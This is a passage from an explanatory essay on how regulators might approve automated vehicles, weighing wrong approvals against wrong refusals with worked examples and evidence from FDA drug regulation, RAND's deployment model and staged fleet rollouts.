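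It is harder to settle how much of a crash report should be secret. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three parts: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description of what happened. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. The Center for Auto Safety's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a podcast episode from the American advocacy group, criticised Tesla for seeking secrecy for its safety filings. NHTSA replies that federal law forbids it to release genuine trade secrets. A detailed account of why a car braked late might help a competitor, but the version number or a plain statement that the car hit a cyclist probably would not.

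Sentinel's design could ease both objections. Companies could keep their recordings, run the same query for NHTSA, and publish only the totals. A query might count how often a company's cars met a stopped school bus and how often they passed it. The FDA can trust Sentinel's totals because insurers have no stake in any one drug. A robotaxi company would be counting its own mistakes, so NHTSA would need to pick some recordings at random and check the count itself.

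## The cost of approving too early and of approving too late

A regulator has to decide before the evidence is complete. A wrong approval lets a harmful product onto the market, and a wrong refusal delays or keeps out a product that would have helped. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors. Both can kill people, but only the victims of a wrong approval can be identified, and their families can sue. Slotkin has in mind the victims of a wrong refusal, who died in ordinary crashes because their city kept safer cars out.

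### What a 2.5 percent limit implies

In the invented region, human drivers cause 100 deaths a year. Suppose a company wants to replace them all with a new automated driving system. Based on track tests and the safety case, the regulator estimates a 70 percent chance that the system is safer and would cause 60 deaths a year, and a 30 percent chance that it is more dangerous and would cause 160. Approval would either prevent 40 deaths a year or cause 60 more.

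The regulator orders a road test that a dangerous system would pass 2.5 percent of the time and a safer one 80 percent of the time. With the same data, an easier pass mark would let through more of both kinds. At the 2.5 percent limit, wrong approvals lead to an average of 0.3 × 0.025 × 60 = 0.45 extra deaths a year, and wrong refusals lead to 0.7 × 0.2 × 40 = 5.6.

| Chance of passing a dangerous system | Chance of failing a safer one | Deaths a year from wrong approval | Deaths a year from wrong refusal | Total |
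|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 41% | 0.1 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| 2.5% | 20% | 0.5 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 6% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 2% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

A limit of about 10 percent leads to the fewest deaths here. For a 2.5 percent limit to be best, the regulator would have to think a death from a wrong approval was more than seven times as bad as one from a wrong refusal. For a 5 percent limit, the ratio would be about three. Some regulators might accept such a ratio, because pedestrians never agreed to the risk. Alternatively, the 2.5 percent limit would be best if the regulator counted all deaths equally but began with only a 24 percent chance that the system was safer. A regulator who uses 2.5 percent because drug trials do is implicitly making one of these judgements.

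### Drugs that arrived late

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the 1962 drug law had harmed patients by requiring proof that drugs work. He estimated from earlier market trends that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without the law, compared with the 16 a year they did introduce (Mulligan, 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*).

That would be good news if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman checked whether the remaining ones were better. Drugs that the American Medical Association considered ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before, and new drugs as a whole kept their sales no better than they had before it. Peltzman concluded that the law had kept out good drugs along with bad ones, and that the net cost to patients was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescriptions.

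The estimate depends on the figure of 41, which nobody could observe. The number of new drugs fell by 54 percent relative to Britain, so a worldwide shortage of ideas is a less likely explanation. A bigger weakness is that sales don't show whether a drug works. For example, doctors willingly prescribed heart drugs that the CAST trial later found increased deaths.

Other critics counted the drugs that reached Americans late, a delay they called the drug lag. William Wardell and Louis Lasagna compared 180 new drugs introduced in the United States or Britain in the decade from 1962 and found that only 21 were first available exclusively in the United States, according to Time's *The Drug Lag*. Wardell also estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from older sedatives because nitrazepam, a safer one, reached the United States five years after Britain, according to the economics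 website Econlib.

Econlib's other example is beta blockers, heart drugs available in Europe from 1967. Much of their benefit is clear only in hindsight, because the large trial showing that one of them prevented deaths after a heart attack came out only in 1981. Britain's early beta blockers also included practolol, which damaged some patients' eyes and bowels and which the FDA never approved. A count of the good drugs that reached the US late leaves out the harm Americans avoided from drugs like practolol.

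In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) tried to measure the harm from approving drugs too early and too late by studying a 1992 law that let the FDA collect fees from companies in return for faster reviews. They estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

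The upper limit looks far too low, because it is based on side-effect reports, which miss most cases. Graham's lower estimate for Vioxx alone was 88,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. If 44 percent of those patients died, each losing 16 years of life, the total loss was more than 600,000 years. That would reverse the result, although a slower review would have stopped Vioxx only if Merck had used the extra time to run a larger trial.

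### Setting the error limit by the disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which error limit would do the least expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) gives the details.

They first estimated how much each error harms a patient. A patient who takes a useless drug suffers its side effects, which they set at 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). A patient who misses an effective drug suffers the disease. They measured the disease's severity by adding deaths to years lived with disability, then dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They then multiplied each harm by the number of patients.

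Trials can also harm patients. Some participants take a useless drug, and recruiting more people delays an effective drug for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that each drug had a 50 percent chance of working, then found the trial size and error limit with the lowest expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best limit on wrong approval | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
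| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The published version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated that an ordinary trial, with a 2.5 percent limit and a 90 percent chance of detecting an effective drug, would be the best design for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of only 0.02.

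If *p* is the chance, once the trial is over, that the drug works, their method amounts to having the FDA approve it when *p* × severity is greater than (1 − *p*) × 0.07. That means approving any pancreatic cancer drug with more than a 9 percent chance of working, while a prostate cancer drug needs a chance above 58 percent.

The high limit for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on assuming that half of the drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that it rises to 51.2 percent if 60 percent of them work. With the same formulas, it falls to about 4 percent if only 10 percent work, which is close to the FDA's usual limit. So the result supports a looser limit for deadly diseases only where there is good reason to expect a drug to work.

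A commentary from FEE, an American free-market group, objects that the analysis understates the harm of caution, because expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs. But if a loose limit gave a useless drug more than a one-in-four chance of passing a trial, companies would have a reason to test more useless drugs, and the share of drugs that work would fall.

The closest equivalent of a disease's severity for cars is how deadly human drivers are. New Mexico's road death rate is nearly three times that of Massachusetts, so New Mexico loses more by refusing a safer system and could reasonably accept weaker evidence.

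### "The Enemy of Good"

To estimate the harm of waiting for safer cars, RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares letting consumers use automated cars that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars are 75 or 90 percent safer. It makes this comparison under 500 sets of assumptions. The model does not forecast how fast traffic grows, how quickly people switch to the new cars, how much extra travel the cars cause, or how their safety changes over time. The user must supply these and the other inputs listed in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017).

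Over 15 years, releasing the cars when they were 10 percent safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for safer ones in nearly all cases. Over 30 years it did so in every case, often by more than half a million lives, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives an example.

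| | Release at 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A hand calculation can approximate the example. If there would be 40,000 deaths a year without the cars, and their use and safety grow steadily, early release saves 840,000 lives and waiting saves about 430,000, nearly the same ratio as RAND's. About 70 percent of the gap arises after 2040, when the cars on sale are equally safe under both policies but early release has put far more of them on the road.

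The cars' safety at launch has little effect on this calculation. If they began 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers and still became 90 percent safer by 2035, early release would save only about 6,000 fewer lives over 50 years, because few people would use the cars while they were dangerous. The argument for early release is therefore almost as strong for cars that drive worse than people. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already raised the possibility of releasing such cars.

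The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the cars improve much faster once the public uses them widely. In the hand calculation, waiting does as well as early release only if testing alone could make the cars 90 percent safer within about six years. Kalra and Groves thought rapid improvement was implausible without wide deployment. But Waymo has about 80 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, with a fleet that drives less than 0.01 percent of American miles. A company can evidently learn a lot from a small fleet, at least about city streets.

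The other assumption is that a later launch delays the switch to safer cars by many years. This is more plausible for cars that people buy than for robotaxis. Most buyers keep a car for a long time, whereas a company can add robotaxis as fast as it can build them and find customers.

Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, when RAND published the report, and RAND says this did not influence it. The report's conclusion is more cautious than its title. It suggests that requiring cars to be somewhere between slightly safer than human drivers and nearly perfect may save the most lives.

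### Whether another year of testing pays

RAND's model treats the cars' safety as known, but a regulator has to decide without knowing it. In the invented region, the new system has a 70% chance of saving 40 lives a year and a 30% chance of causing 60 extra deaths a year. If the regulator approved it today and it stayed in use for ten years, it would save an average of 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 lives a year, or 100 over the decade. The actual outcome would be either 400 lives saved or 600 lost.

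Alternatively, the regulator could require one more year of testing. Suppose for simplicity that the test always gives the right answer. The regulator would then approve the system only if it was safer, and an approved system would run for nine years. Waiting would therefore save an average of 0.7 × 40 × 9 = 252 lives, which makes it clearly the better choice.

The price of the extra year is the 28 lives the system would have saved on average if it was safer. The benefit is avoiding ten years of a dangerous system, which would cost an average of 0.3 × 60 × 10 = 180 lives. In general, if *p* is the chance that the system is safer, *G* the lives it would then save each year, *B* the lives it would otherwise cost each year, and *T* the years of use, waiting pays when

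*T* × (1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *G*.

With these numbers, the regulator should wait unless it is at least 94 percent confident that the system is safer.

Because real tests are sometimes wrong, waiting would save 198 lives with the 2.5 percent limit and 220 with the 10 percent limit, instead of 252. Both are still better than approving today. A test that accurate would take about 600 million miles if it counted only deaths, roughly three times what Waymo's fleet would drive in a year at its early 2026 pace. A year might therefore be too short unless the regulator also counted injuries.

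The starting figure of 70 percent matters as much as the test. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post about Bayesian drug trials, praises the FDA for treating such a figure as information available before the study rather than as a subjective belief. It also points out that people who design conventional trials already use prior information to choose the sample size. A car regulator could apply the FDA's rules for priors to the 70 percent.

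### When the regulator can withdraw the cars quickly

Now suppose the regulator can end the service within six months if the system turns out to be dangerous. Approving today would then save an expected 0.7 × 40 × 10 = 280 lives and lose an expected 0.3 × 60 × 0.5 = 9. The net gain of 271 lives is better than waiting for even a perfect test. The regulator should then approve today if it is more than 43 percent confident that the system is safer, down from 94 percent.

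Waiting becomes the better choice again if withdrawal would take more than about 19 months. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the dragging, but the FDA took two and a half years to remove Makena after proposing its removal. Withdrawal also gets harder as people come to depend on a product. If the region's residents had sold their own cars, the regulator could not end the service in six months without stranding them.

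Early deaths could also make the public reject safer systems. Suppose a dangerous system alarmed the region so much that it refused a rival's safer one for five years. That refusal would lead to 200 more deaths, or 60 when weighted by its probability. The expected number of lives saved by approving today would fall from 271 to 211, and waiting would again be better.

The evidence on backlash is mixed. After RotaShield was withdrawn in 1999, the United States had no rotavirus vaccine until 2006, partly because Merck had to run a very large trial. But Waymo kept expanding after Cruise's failure. Delaying approval would not remove the risk of a backlash, since RAND warns that a crash involving even a relatively safe car could halt the industry.

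### Safer roads and extra trips

Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, object that promoters present self-driving cars as the only answer to road deaths. They point to seat-belt laws, lower speed limits and roads designed to allow for human error. Minnesota took that approach to road design, and its road deaths fell by 40 percent in ten years. They also cite a Maryland study in which fatal crash rates fell by 100 percent at junctions converted to roundabouts. Any one junction has few fatal crashes, so chance probably explains part of that fall.

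These measures are worth taking whether or not the regulator approves the cars, but they can change the calculation. If stricter enforcement against drunk driving cut the region's deaths from 100 to 80, a safer automated system would prevent 20 deaths a year instead of 40, and a dangerous one would cause 80 extra deaths instead of 60. Without a quick way to withdraw the system, approving it today would then cause an average of 10 extra deaths a year instead of preventing 10. Roundabouts might make less difference to the decision, because they would make automated cars safer too.

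Bailey and Erickson, like Zipper, warn that the cars could lead people to travel more. This is a stronger objection to releasing the cars when they are 10 percent safer than to waiting until they are 90 percent safer. If people travelled 11 percent farther in the 10 percent safer cars, the benefit would disappear, while the 90 percent safer cars would save lives until people travelled ten times as far. If the cars improved as quickly as RAND assumes, the problem would mostly affect the early years, when few people used them.

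### Starting with a small fleet

The regulator could approve a system in stages, letting the company handle 5 percent of the region's driving at first, instead of either approving it for the whole region or keeping it out. Montazerhodjat and Lo mention proposals for approving drugs in stages.

A small fleet would take about 20 months to drive the 600 million miles needed to judge its death rate, while a fleet that had replaced every driver would take one month. Either way, a dangerous system would cause about five extra deaths before the evidence was clear. But if officials then took five months to withdraw the system, the full fleet would cause another 25 extra deaths, and the small one would cause about one.

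If the system is safer, however, keeping it to 5 percent of driving fails to save 38 lives a year. The regulator could shorten the delay by using injuries to decide how fast the fleet may grow. Human drivers would have about 285 reported injuries a year over the small fleet's mileage at Kalra and Paddock's rate, so a large difference would show up within weeks. If the company were allowed to double its fleet every three months as long as injuries stayed low, the fleet would reach a total of 600 million miles in the ninth month. The regulator could then check deaths as well, while people were still doing four-fifths of the driving.
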